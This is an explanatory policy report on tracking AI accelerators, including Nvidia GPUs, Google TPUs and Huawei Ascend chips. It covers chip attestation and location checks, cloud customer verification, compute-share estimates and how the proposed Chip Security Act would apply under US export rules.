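# Custom and Chinese AI accelerators under chip tracking rules and cloud customer verification

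## Accelerators, chip-level mechanisms and cloud customer checks

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the large matrix calculations needed to train and run AI models. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best-known kind. Google, Amazon and the Chinese company Huawei also design accelerators, including Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of its TPUs.

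The United States restricts where the most powerful accelerators may go, and some governments also want to know who uses them in bulk. Researchers and legislators have proposed two kinds of check. A chip-level mechanism is a security function in a chip, its firmware (the low-level software that starts and runs the hardware) or its other software that lets an outsider confirm a fact about the chip, such as which country it is in. Cloud customer verification requires companies that rent out computing power to establish who their customers are. Most proposals for chip-level mechanisms focus on Nvidia's products. They are harder to apply when a chip's designer never sells it or answers to a government that is unwilling to help.

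### What an accelerator does

A neural network turns its input, such as a sentence or a picture, into a list of numbers, then multiplies that list by one large table of numbers after another. Multiplying two tables of 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns by the standard method takes about two trillion additions and multiplications. Most of these steps do not depend on each other's results, so a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units can do them side by side. An ordinary processor has far fewer such units and uses more of its circuitry to handle varied instructions quickly.

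One addition or multiplication of this kind is a floating-point operation, or FLOP ("floating-point" refers to the way a computer stores numbers with a fractional part). People use the abbreviation loosely for both an amount of work and a speed. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, keep the two apart: FLOP counts the work done over a period, while FLOP/s, operations per second, measures the capacity available at a given moment. To get from one to the other for a whole cluster, they multiply:

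total FLOP = number of accelerators × peak FLOP/s of each × share of the peak actually reached × seconds of use

A thousand accelerators, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s and running at 40% of that peak, perform about 10^24 FLOP in thirty days. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10^25 FLOP, a threshold this cluster would take about ten months to reach. Chip export rules have to be based on speed, because a chip has not computed anything when it is exported. Applying a rule based on total training computation requires someone to know how long the chips ran and for whom.

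### Who designs, makes, owns, operates and rents a chip

Five parties can be involved with one accelerator. The designer designs the circuits and writes the firmware. A foundry manufactures the chip. Very few foundries can make advanced chips, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States as dominant in 2023. The owner buys the chip, the operator runs the data center that houses it, and the customer rents time on it.

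A merchant chip is an accelerator designed for sale to any buyer, such as an Nvidia or AMD GPU. A custom accelerator, such as Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium, is one that a company designs mainly for its own data centers. Either kind can be Chinese, which here means that its designer is subject to Chinese law. Huawei sells Ascend chips to other companies and also rents them out through its own cloud. Epoch AI attributes all Ascend chips to Chinese customers because it found no evidence of significant sales abroad.

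| Role | Nvidia GPU in a rented cluster | TPU in Google's cloud | TPU sold to another company | Huawei Ascend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | Nvidia | Google | Google | Huawei |
| Foundry | TSMC | TSMC | TSMC | SMIC, a Chinese foundry |
| Owner | A cloud company | Google | The buyer | A Chinese company, sometimes Huawei |
| Operator | The cloud company or its landlord | Google | The buyer or its landlord | A Chinese company, sometimes Huawei |
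| Customer | An AI developer | An outside developer, or none when Google uses the chip itself | None, if the buyer uses the chip itself | Mostly Chinese firms |

### One Nvidia GPU, from design to use

Nvidia designs its GPUs and TSMC makes them, so a regulator can ask either company how many exist. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, already requires foundries to file quarterly reports that include details about some of the chip designers they work for.

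Once the GPU goes on sale, some buyers deal with Nvidia directly, some buy finished servers from builders such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo, and others buy from resellers, which get their stock from a few large distributors. Avellar and Grunewald describe the resellers as numerous small firms scattered around the world. Nvidia can tell a regulator which server builder or distributor took the chip, but perhaps not who has it now.

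Under US rules, Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what happens after a resale unless they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert the chip, which means moving it to a country or user without authorization after export. But a seller must ask questions if a transaction shows warning signs, and it may not deliberately keep itself ignorant. The foreign reseller is also liable, because US rules still apply to the chips after export. BIS can fine the reseller on its own authority, but an arrest requires an indictment and an extradition, and BIS cannot easily inspect a foreign company's books.

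The GPU may lawfully end up with a cloud company such as CoreWeave, which rents it to an AI developer. This arrangement is common. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are among the largest users of AI computing power but own very little of the hardware. CoreWeave can say where the chip is, whose account is using it and for how many hours. Cloud providers already collect this data, along with power draw and network traffic, for billing and to catch fraud. The developer would have to explain what it is computing and why.

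### One TPU, from design to use

Google designs the TPU with Broadcom, an American chip company that manages its manufacture and sells Google the finished chips. Until recently, Google installed TPUs only in its own data centers, where its researchers used them or customers rented them through Google's cloud. There was no distributor or reseller, so a regulator could ask Google nearly every question about a chip, from its serial number to the name on the account using it.

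That is convenient, but it also makes the chips harder to verify independently. For an Nvidia GPU, an investigator can compare the seller's invoice with the buyer's stock list. For a TPU that never leaves Google, the only outside records are shipment counts from Broadcom and the foundry, which don't cover what happens after the chips reach Google.

Google's TPUs are moving beyond its own data centers. In July 2026, Google's executives told investors that the TPU was becoming a hardware business as well as a cloud service, though Google still kept most of the chips for itself (Ghoshal, *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*, 2026). By October, Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, was describing sales of complete TPU systems to customers for their own data centers and to other providers, including Oracle and a company named Crux AI (Haranas, *Google Cloud Sales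 Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*, 2026). Oracle plans to offer TPUs in its cloud in 2027, the first time a rival cloud will do so (Hale, *'The next generation of AI will require a diverse range of compute'*, 2026). TPUs already run in Meta's data centers, according to Tom's Hardware (*Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*). OpenAI also plans to buy some, according to a single unnamed source in The Information's *OpenAI, a Longtime Nvidia Customer, Plans to Buy Google’s AI Chips*.

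"Custom" describes where the TPU came from better than where any given TPU is today. Two identical TPUs can pose different problems for a regulator if one is in Google's own data center and the other is in a data center Google has never entered. A company can also have several roles. Google designs one accelerator, buys another from Nvidia, rents out both through its cloud, and is a customer of SpaceX, which now rents out part of its data centers. A rule therefore has to assign duties to a specific role, such as chip designer or cloud provider, rather than to "the company".

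### Checking an object

A chip-level mechanism confirms a chip's identity, the firmware it is running, or its approximate location. Identity must be confirmed first, and serial numbers alone are not enough because a smuggler can move or forge the stickers that carry them.

Attestation is the stronger method. The chip sends a cryptographically signed message that proves its identity and what software it is running. Ansari, drawing on work by the research organization RAND, describes how this works in Nvidia's H100 GPU. Secret keys are fused into the silicon at manufacture. When the chip starts, it checks that its firmware has a valid signature before running it. On request, the chip signs a report on its state, and a verifier checks the signature against what the designer has published. Each request includes a fresh random number so that an old reply can't be reused. The scheme depends on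 the root of trust, the small protected part of the chip that holds the secret key, because anyone who extracts that key can impersonate the chip.

Nvidia built this attestation feature for commercial reasons, because cloud customers wanted assurance that the machine's owner could not read their data. A government that relies on it faces tougher opponents, including states that can take the chip apart in a laboratory. Ansari judges the gap between the commercial feature and one that could withstand such opponents to be substantial, though narrowing. Attestation also doesn't work while a chip is in transit or in a warehouse, because a chip without power or a network connection cannot respond.

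Attestation alone does not show where a chip is. Locating it requires a trusted computer at a known place to time the chip's replies, which limits how far away the chip can be. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require some check of this kind on exported accelerators. These checks rely on trust in the chip's designer, which controls the keys and the firmware. The mechanism itself offers few ways for an outsider who doubts the designer to check its claims.

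### Checking an account

Cloud customer verification checks the person or company using a cloud service. It is also called know-your-customer (KYC), a term from banking, where a bank must establish who is behind an account before it handles the money. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) applies the idea to computing. A provider would ask for the customer's legal identity, its ultimate owners and the purpose of the work, and would report some large or high-risk users to the government.

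The term "know your customer" has an older use in this field, which causes confusion. BIS has long published know-your-customer guidance for exporters, which concerns the buyer of a chip. The exporter may never have heard of the people who rent it.

Cloud customer checks don't depend on the make of the chip. Google's cloud offers Nvidia's accelerators alongside its own TPUs, as its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on the *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026), and one customer file can cover both. A location check in Nvidia's firmware would not cover the TPUs.

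A cloud provider that checks accounts can also act later. Egan and Heim point out that a provider can limit or cut off a customer's access at any time, whereas nobody can recall a chip after export or control what it is used for. But customers can try another provider if one refuses them, or split their work among several so that none sees a large total.

Chip location checks and cloud customer checks each miss what the other can detect. A GPU licensed for a data center in Malaysia will pass every location test even while a company barred from buying it rents it from abroad. A cloud provider can know its customers thoroughly and still not know that a crate of GPUs left a reseller's warehouse for Shenzhen. Avellar and Grunewald divide verification into location, user and use, and use is the hardest to establish. A well-documented customer, using a chip that is where it should be, may still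 be training something it did not declare.

### Aims, and what each check needs in order to work

Export control is the more immediate purpose. Erich Grunewald explained in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that, in the usual smuggling pattern, a shell company or distributor imports GPUs legally into a third country, relabels them and ships them on to China. A location check should expose a smuggled chip once someone switches it on in the wrong place and the verifier asks for proof of location. Customer checks are aimed at buyers who rent chips through the cloud instead of smuggling them.

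The other purpose is to let governments know who is conducting large AI training runs, and on what scale. Ansari argues that computing power suits this better than data or algorithms because large training runs need conspicuous amounts of electricity and equipment, governments can restrict access to the chips, and computing operations can be counted. The two purposes require different coverage. An American laboratory that trains a model in Iowa on American chips raises no question of chip smuggling, but a government seeking early warning would want to know about the training.

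A chip-level mechanism needs a designer to build it and a law that binds the designer. US law can bind both Nvidia and Google, but a requirement triggered by export may never apply to a TPU that stays in Google's American data centers. Huawei could build a location check into its Ascend chips, but the US government has no practical way to make it do so and would have little reason to trust the result.

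A customer check needs a provider, a customer and a law that binds the provider. When Google trains its own models on its own TPUs, there is no customer to verify. Egan and Heim noted this gap in 2023 and suggested that large technology companies might keep comparable records of their internal use, but left the question for further research. A company that buys accelerators and runs them itself also falls outside the check. Even where there is a customer, there may be no law that requires the check. As of July 2026, US export rules did not directly regulate access to chips through the cloud. Once Oracle starts renting out TPUs, it will know who is using them, while Google will be the company that could build a location check into them.

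## Counting the accelerators and finding who owns them

At the end of 2025, Nvidia-designed chips supplied about two-thirds of the world's AI computing power, and Google's TPUs supplied a little under a fifth. A tracking rule that relies on Nvidia alone would therefore miss about a third of that computing power. These figures come from Epoch AI, which keeps separate open databases of accelerator sales and owners. They are estimates, because chip designers seldom publish shipment numbers, and one of them fell by almost half after a single company announcement.

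### One unit for different chips

Counting chips understates Nvidia's share of computing power. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million accelerators by late 2025. Nvidia accounted for about half of the units but over 66% of the computing power.

To compare unlike chips, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts them all into H100-equivalents, after the Nvidia GPU that AI companies used most in 2023 and 2024:

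H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of that chip ÷ the same figure for an H100)

An 8-bit operation works on numbers stored in eight binary digits, a format that large AI developers now commonly use. Google's seventh-generation TPU, the TPUv7, can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Amazon's Trainium2 can perform about two-thirds as many as an H100. It is a coincidence that the 20 million accelerators also add up to about 20 million H100-equivalents.

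The conversion uses specifications on paper and ignores memory and the links between chips, which matter a lot for inference (running a finished model). Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* uses an index that includes both. On that index, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while 8-bit computing power grew about 2.6-fold. A designer's share could therefore look different in another unit. But total processing performance, the measure in US export rules, usually gives much the same ratios as the H100-equivalent, because it multiplies operations per second by the bit length of the numbers, and chips generally run half as fast when the numbers are twice as long.

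### Estimates by designer

| Designer | Cumulative H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Share | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | About 13.2 million | 66% | Nvidia's revenue |
| Google (TPU) | Almost 4 million | 19% | Broadcom's revenue |
| AMD | About 1.2 million | 6% | AMD's revenue, only partly broken down |
| Amazon (Trainium2) | About 0.9 million | 5% | Amazon's own chip count |
| Huawei (Ascend) | About 0.7 million | 4% | Analysts' shipment figures |

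These shares are rounded, and AMD's is simply what remains after subtracting the others from 20 million, so it absorbs their errors.

Nvidia is the easiest to estimate because it reports its revenue from computing products every quarter. Epoch AI divides that revenue among chip models, using executives' remarks to investors, and then divides each part by an average price. The result can be compared with figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million GPUs of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, both excluding China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hopper and 2.54 million Blackwell GPUs.

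Epoch AI bases its estimate of TPU numbers on Broadcom's AI chip revenue, which was about $20 billion in 2025. Custom accelerators made up around 65% of that, or $13 billion, and Google probably paid about $12 billion of it. Nobody publishes the price of a TPU, so Epoch AI adds up the likely cost of the silicon, memory, packaging and assembly, then assumes that Broadcom keeps about 60% of the sale price as gross profit. The median estimate is $12,000 for a TPUv7 and $4,100 for the older, smaller TPUv6e. Google's $12 billion would buy a million TPUv7s or 2.9 million TPUv6es, so the result depends heavily on which models Broadcom was making and when. In January 2026 Epoch AI revised its assumptions about the mix of models and Broadcom's profit, which raised the estimated number of TPUs by only 5% but their estimated computing power by 36%.

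Epoch AI's figure for Amazon has changed more. It first estimated about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, based on Amazon's statements about two data centers it runs for Anthropic and on satellite images of the sites. Amazon then told investors in February 2026 that it had "landed" 1.4 million, and Epoch AI adopted that number. The total leaves out Trainium3, which became generally available in December 2025, because there was too little information to estimate it.

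AMD does not regularly separate accelerators from ordinary processors when it reports data center revenue. The strongest evidence of its accelerator sales is its statement that they exceeded $5 billion in 2024.

For Huawei, Epoch AI combines other analysts' shipment estimates, which disagree. For 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000 Ascend chips, the brokerage Bernstein 700,000 and the US Commerce Department 200,000. Epoch AI settled on about 800,000 chips, equivalent to 530,000 H100s (90% range 450,000 to 620,000). That range looks too narrow, because the Commerce Department's 200,000 chips would equal only about 150,000 H100s even if all of them were the stronger 910C model. Epoch AI suggests that the department may have counted only chips made entirely within China's supply chain, which would explain the gap, but the department's figure may also be an accurate total.

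In most of Epoch AI's 90% ranges, the high end is about twice the low end. The range for TPUs is narrower, from 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100-equivalents.

Another way to count accelerators is by the capacity to manufacture them. Most of these accelerators need CoWoS, an advanced TSMC packaging process that joins the processor to its memory, and TSMC has limited capacity for it. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) reports that Nvidia has secured roughly 60% of this capacity, Broadcom about 15% and AMD about 11%. These shares don't measure computing power, and Broadcom's includes chips for customers other than Google, but the ranking is the same.

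### Designers missing from the totals

Epoch AI leaves out Microsoft's Maia, Meta's MTIA, Intel's Gaudi and the chips of start-ups such as Cerebras and SambaNova. It estimates that the omitted designers together probably account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. It acknowledges that this estimate rests partly on limited research and partly on tacit knowledge that a company as large in this market as AMD would be hard to miss.

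Meta said in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of MTIA chips, though most were probably early models with a small fraction of an H100's computing power. That may change as Meta deploys newer models. According to Tom's Hardware, it plans four new generations through 2027, and one of them, the MTIA 400, is rated for higher 8-bit performance than the TPUv7. Microsoft began deploying Maia 200 in January 2026 but has published little about volumes.

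Among Chinese designers other than Huawei, Epoch AI has figures only for Cambricon, which is listed in Shanghai and publishes its unit sales in its annual report. Cambricon sold 117,436 units across all products in 2025, of which Epoch AI attributes about 110,000 to the company's main accelerator. Those 110,000 chips have the combined computing power of fewer than 30,000 H100s. Cambricon is one of the smallest designers in the data, but its sales figure is one of the most exact. The data does not include Baidu's Kunlun chips or those of Hygon, Moore Threads and MetaX.

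### How much a rule would miss

Suppose that a chip-level mechanism worked perfectly on every accelerator of the designers that built it, including chips already installed. The share it missed would be:

| Designers that build the mechanism | Missed, among the five designers above | Missed, if omitted designers hold 10% of the world total |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 34% | 41% |
| Nvidia and AMD | 28% | 35% |
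| Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon | 4% | 14% |

Extending the rule to AMD, the other large seller of merchant chips, barely narrows the gap. Extending it to custom accelerators closes most of the gap, and Google accounts for most of that change. Errors in the TPU estimate alone could move the first figure from 34% to anywhere between 31% and 36%.

If the rule applied to every American designer, the last row would be between 4% and 14%, depending on how much of the omitted computing power is Chinese. All the omitted designers that Epoch AI names are American, which suggests a figure toward the lower end.

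These percentages cover all AI computing, so they overstate the gap for a government concerned only with smuggling. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates from customs and production records that 72% of the computing power shipped since 2022 is in the United States. A rule that applies only to exported chips could cover at most the other 28%, which includes chips that China made for itself.

### New shipments and the installed stock

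A mechanism that exists only in new chips starts with no coverage and gains it as companies buy. It gains quickly, because sales are growing so fast. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If each year's sales are 2.5 times the previous year's, the latest year accounts for 60% of everything ever sold:

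1 ÷ (1 + 1/2.5 + 1/2.5² + …) = 1 − 1/2.5 = 0.6

If Nvidia's own sales kept up that pace, a mechanism built into every new Nvidia GPU would be in more than half of Nvidia's total capacity after a year.

Fast growth has also made the shares from the end of 2025 out of date. The computing power of Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, also by Josh You. Computing power grew faster than the number of chips, which rose by about 65% to roughly 800,000, because the mix shifted to more powerful models. In those two quarters Broadcom shipped about 3 million H100-equivalents, three-quarters as much as Google had accumulated by the end of 2025.

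A rough extrapolation shows how much larger TPUs' share of new sales can be than their share of the total stock. All tracked designers sold a little over 10 million H100-equivalents in 2025. At 2.5-fold annual growth, they would have sold about 7 million in the third quarter of 2026 alone, with TPUs making up nearly 30%. The cumulative total would have reached about 36 million, including between 7 and 8 million for TPUs, or about a fifth. A regulator who looked only at the stock would see little change since 2025 and could overlook that a mechanism limited to Nvidia was missing nearly 30% of new computing power, even before counting chips from AMD, Amazon or Huawei.

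Published market shares are often based on counts of servers or chips, which don't translate directly into shares of computing power. Tom's Hardware cites a forecast that servers with custom accelerators will make up 27.8% of AI server shipments in 2026, and that shipments of custom accelerators will grow by 44.6%, against 16.1% for merchant GPUs. *Google could build more AI accelerators than Nvidia sells in 2028* (Shilov, 2026) reports an analyst's forecast of the number of chips.

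### Who owns them

Epoch AI estimates that five American hyperscalers, the companies that run data centers on the largest scale, held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total. Most of that is TPUs, while the other four had bought mostly Nvidia chips. An article on longform.social quotes Epoch AI's figures for those four: just under 3.5 million H100-equivalents for Microsoft, about 2.5 million for Amazon, 2.25 million for Meta and just over 1 million for Oracle.

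These numbers are less certain than the sales figures because they depend on further estimates. Nvidia says only that its largest customers together account for around half of its data center revenue. Epoch AI divides that half among the five companies using financial analysts' estimates, then checks the result against each company's spending on buildings and equipment. It assigns every TPU to Google and every Trainium chip to Amazon, a simplification that will become less accurate as other owners acquire TPUs.

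Chinese companies own just over 5% of the total, and about another quarter belongs to all other owners, such as smaller cloud companies, AI developers, governments and universities. Epoch AI has no full breakdown of this last group. That is a problem for export enforcement, because a shell company that buys GPUs to smuggle them would be in this group.

The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Adding the median would raise China's share to about 8%. Customs and production records since 2022 suggest about 10%, including chips that China makes itself. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat Chinese data on AI computing clusters as a lower bound, because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure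 is opaque.

Owning a chip is also different from using it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, out of perhaps 16 million in operation. The other 4 million of the 20 million sold were probably not yet online. Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, probably used slightly under half of the company's share.

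### What a regulator can learn from public information

Developers could help by naming the hardware they used to train their models, but many do not. In *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) examined the 4,000 models most downloaded as of early May 2026 on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish AI models. They believe theirs is the first systematic audit of its kind.

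Their software read each model's description page and any linked research paper or code. It searched for terms tied to a particular chip designer, such as CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, or the names of Trainium's software tools. It identified the designer directly when the evidence was strong and used a language model when the evidence was weak. The software found signs of Nvidia hardware for 1,581 of 3,876 models, or 41%, and no sign of any designer for more than 40%.

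The Nvidia count may be too high, because a mention of CUDA can be an instruction for running a model rather than a record of how the developer trained it. The audit also gives a small model the same weight as one that took thousands of accelerators to train, so its percentages are a poor measure of computing power. It is more useful for showing what developers disclose. Among notable laboratories, Ríos and colleagues found that only the Chinese company Zhipu AI named Huawei's Ascend in its training documents. News reports say that DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, has also trained on Ascend chips, but its model pages and technical reports do not mention this. OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly known links to Nvidia, Google and Amazon hardware, but neither discloses which chips it used to train each model.

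A regulator can learn from public sources which designers and owners are large enough to matter, and roughly how fast each is growing. That is enough to decide whether a rule should cover TPUs, but enforcing one requires serial numbers, delivery addresses and the names of tenants. Epoch AI acknowledges that even the totals depend on what companies choose to tell investors and on the research that analysts release for free.

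Broadcom is an American company and knows how many TPUs it has delivered, so BIS could use its legal powers to request that number instead of estimating it from revenue, margins and guessed prices. BIS has no such power over Huawei or its Chinese foundry, SMIC, and outside estimates of Huawei's 2025 output differ by a factor of four.

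## Deciding which chips a tracking rule covers

Google's TPUs supply about a fifth of the world's AI computing power. Whether a tracking rule covers a particular TPU depends on the law and can change when the chip crosses a border. The main proposal, the Chip Security Act, takes most of its scope from existing US export rules. Anyone applying it would have to determine, in order, whether the chip is subject to those rules, whether it is powerful enough, whether someone is exporting it, and whether an exclusion applies.

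### Is the chip subject to US export rules?

The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS administers, apply to everything in the United States and to American-made goods anywhere in the world. They also apply to some foreign-made goods, which matters for accelerators because TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan.

A foreign-made product can come under the regulations because of its parts. For most destinations, this happens when controlled American parts account for more than 25% of its value. The foreign direct product rule goes further and can apply to a chip with no American parts at all. The chip qualifies as a "direct product" in either of two cases:

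- It is the immediate result of certain controlled American technology or software, such as chip design programs.
- It comes from a factory in which a major piece of equipment is itself the immediate result of such technology or software.

Nearly every advanced chip factory uses etching, deposition or inspection machines from American companies such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, so the second case covers most of the world's accelerators. The designer's nationality makes no difference. In 2020, BIS used a version of the rule against Huawei, which designed its chips in China and had TSMC make them in Taiwan. Because TSMC's factories relied on American tools, BIS could require a license for the sales, and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei.

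Whether the rule covers a direct product also depends on where the chip is going. BIS has written several versions of the rule for different goods and buyers. The version for advanced computing chips, which BIS expanded in October 2023, applies to shipments to China and more than 40 other countries, and to companies headquartered in China wherever they operate. A January 2025 rule was meant to control these chips worldwide, but the Commerce Department announced that May that it would not enforce the rule. A chip shipped directly from Taiwan to a friendly country may therefore fall outside the regulations, although the same chip would be covered if it were shipped from a warehouse in Texas.

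### Is it powerful enough?

BIS gives controlled goods classification numbers. Powerful accelerators fall under 3A090, and servers that contain them fall under 4A090. A note to 3A090 lists GPUs, TPUs and application-specific chips among the types it can cover. The test itself is a calculation that works the same way for every designer:

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers

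The official formula counts each multiplication and the addition that follows it as one step, then doubles the result. Data sheets usually count the two operations separately already, so their figures can go straight into the formula above. Some other details can change the result:

- Many accelerators run faster when they can skip zeros in the data, and designers like to advertise that higher speed. BIS uses the speed without skipping.
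- If a chip handles numbers of several lengths, BIS uses whichever length gives the highest score.
- If a chip has several processing units, BIS adds up their scores.

Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second with zero-skipping, which is twice the speed without it. The score is therefore:

989 × 16 = 15,824

Using the 8-bit speed gives almost the same answer.

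BIS also calculates performance density, which is the total processing performance divided by the area of the chip's logic circuitry in square millimeters. It set these thresholds in October 2023:

| Category | Total processing performance | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 or more, but below 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but below 5.92 |
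| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but below 5.92 |

BIS has since amended the entry, for example by adding high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, so anyone classifying a chip should check these numbers against the current Commerce Control List.

The density test stops designers from avoiding controls by dividing one large chip into several small ones. Google's older TPU v5e, for instance, performs 197 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 3,152. That is below the 4,800 threshold, but 3A090.a still covers the chip if its logic area is no more than about 532 square millimeters (3,152 ÷ 5.92).

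For recent accelerators the density test rarely matters, because their total scores are so high. The figures below come from the designers' own documents:

| Accelerator | Operations per second | Bit length | Total processing performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 989 trillion | 16 | 15,824 |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 trillion | 8 | 36,000 |
| Google TPUv7 | 4,614 trillion | 8 | 36,912 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 2,517 trillion | 8 | 20,136 |
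| Huawei Ascend 910C | 752 trillion | 16 | 12,032 |
| Huawei Ascend 950 | 1,000 trillion | 8 | 8,000 |

All six score well above 4,800, and Google's TPUv7 scores slightly higher than Nvidia's B200. Trainium3's score depends heavily on the bit length used. Amazon rates the chip at only 671 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers, which would give a score of 10,736, about half the 8-bit result. The Ascend 910C figure comes from a 2025 paper by Huawei engineers, and the 950 figure comes from a product roadmap that Huawei presented the same year, before the chip went on sale.

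A chip's specifications are not always public, and a foundry may know little about what its customer's design can do. Since January 2025, BIS has told foundries to presume that any logic chip made with a 16-nanometer or more advanced process is a data center chip in category 3A090.a. A foundry can set that presumption aside if, for example, BIS has approved the designer or a trusted packaging company confirms that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors.

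Designers can also build chips that fall just below fixed thresholds. Nvidia built the H20 for the Chinese market with a score of 2,368 and a performance density of about 2.9, just outside every category in the table of thresholds. The US government told Nvidia in April 2025 that it needed a license for the H20 anyway, citing the risk that the chip would end up in Chinese supercomputers. BIS can impose such a requirement on a company by letter without changing the published list.

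A 3A090 classification does not ban a chip's export, and some exports of 3A090 chips need no license. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Washington allows sales to China of the H200, which has the same total processing performance as the H100, case by case. The Chip Security Act would use the same classification to decide which chips need a tracking mechanism when they are exported to any foreign country.

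### Is anyone exporting it?

Exports, reexports and in-country transfers would trigger the Act. An export takes a chip out of the United States, and a reexport takes it from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer changes the chip's user or use within a foreign country, which can happen without moving the chip.

Because of that third category, the Act could affect chips that left the United States years earlier. If a Malaysian data center bought Nvidia GPUs in 2024 and sold them to another Malaysian company in 2028, the sale would count as an in-country transfer, and the GPUs would need a mechanism at that point. If the first owner kept them, the main requirement would never apply. Renting out time on a chip is not an export of the chip, even if the customer is in China.

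The Act takes its definitions of these movements from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, where they refer only to items already subject to US control. The Act has no foreign direct product rule of its own, so if BIS's rule does not apply to a chip shipped directly from Taiwan to a friendly country, the Act may not either. Many Nvidia servers bound for Southeast Asia leave from factories in Asia and could fall into this gap. Congress could close it by naming such shipments in the text, or BIS could widen its rule by regulation.

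### Does an exclusion apply?

The exclusions are in the Act itself. In June 2026, Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, proposed adding a detailed version of the Act to the annual defense bill. That version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), covers products classified under 3A090, 4A090 and 5A002.z, along with related numbers ending in ".z". Products with strong encryption often belong under 5A002, and the suffix marks those that also meet the performance limits for advanced chips. Adding encryption to an accelerator therefore wouldn't remove it from the Act's coverage.

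The text also covers "other functionally equivalent or substantially similar items" without defining them. That could let Commerce include a chip such as the H20, which is useful for AI but scores just below the thresholds. It could also lead to disputes, because a designer couldn't be sure from a chip's score alone that it was exempt.

Huizenga's text then removes several kinds of product:

- Chips and products that nobody designed or marketed for data centers are out. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, scores about 5,300 and meets the 3A090 threshold, but the Act would not apply to it.
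- Ordinary processors are out, unless they are "graphics processing units or similar products". A TPU is plainly closer to a GPU than to an ordinary processor. A product that combines both kinds of circuitry, such as AMD's MI300A, might need a ruling.
- Switch chips that mainly route traffic across a network are out.

The design and marketing test could be easy to misuse, since a buyer can put a card marketed for gaming in a data center. The existing 3A090 entry is stricter because it exempts chips not meant for data centers only if they score below 4,800.

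The Act's requirements would not apply to chips in the United States, where most of the world's AI computing power is. That limit is sensible for a law against smuggling, but it means the Act could not help reveal large training runs there.

### What the Act would require

Under Huizenga's text, Commerce would have to ensure that every covered chip has a chip security mechanism when it is exported, reexported or transferred. The mechanism must allow reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under a US arms embargo, such as China or Russia, or any other country that Commerce adds. It does not have to show exactly where the chip is, so it could meet the Act's requirements without detecting that a GPU licensed for Malaysia was in Singapore.

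Commerce could accept on-site audits or inventories, signed statements by a US-headquartered or otherwise reliable company that all its chips are accounted for, or location checks through a trusted landmark server. It could also accept any other method or combination of methods that it finds can show with significant confidence that no chips have been illegally diverted. The text calls the signed statements "attestations", but they are unrelated to the cryptographic messages of the same name that a chip produces.

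Only the landmark server check necessarily depends on a function in the chip or its software. A designer that has never built a location check could still sell abroad if Commerce accepted audits instead. Commerce could also vary its requirements by region and company, so a cloud company with its own guarded buildings might face a lighter check than a reseller with no fixed customers.

The text places the requirement on the product and leaves Commerce to specify which companies must comply, but it exempts companies that only fabricate chips. TSMC would therefore have no duty to add mechanisms to Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs, while Intel and Samsung, which run foundries and also design chips, could have duties for their own designs. Nvidia and Google are clearly designers. Broadcom's position is less certain because it helps design the TPU.

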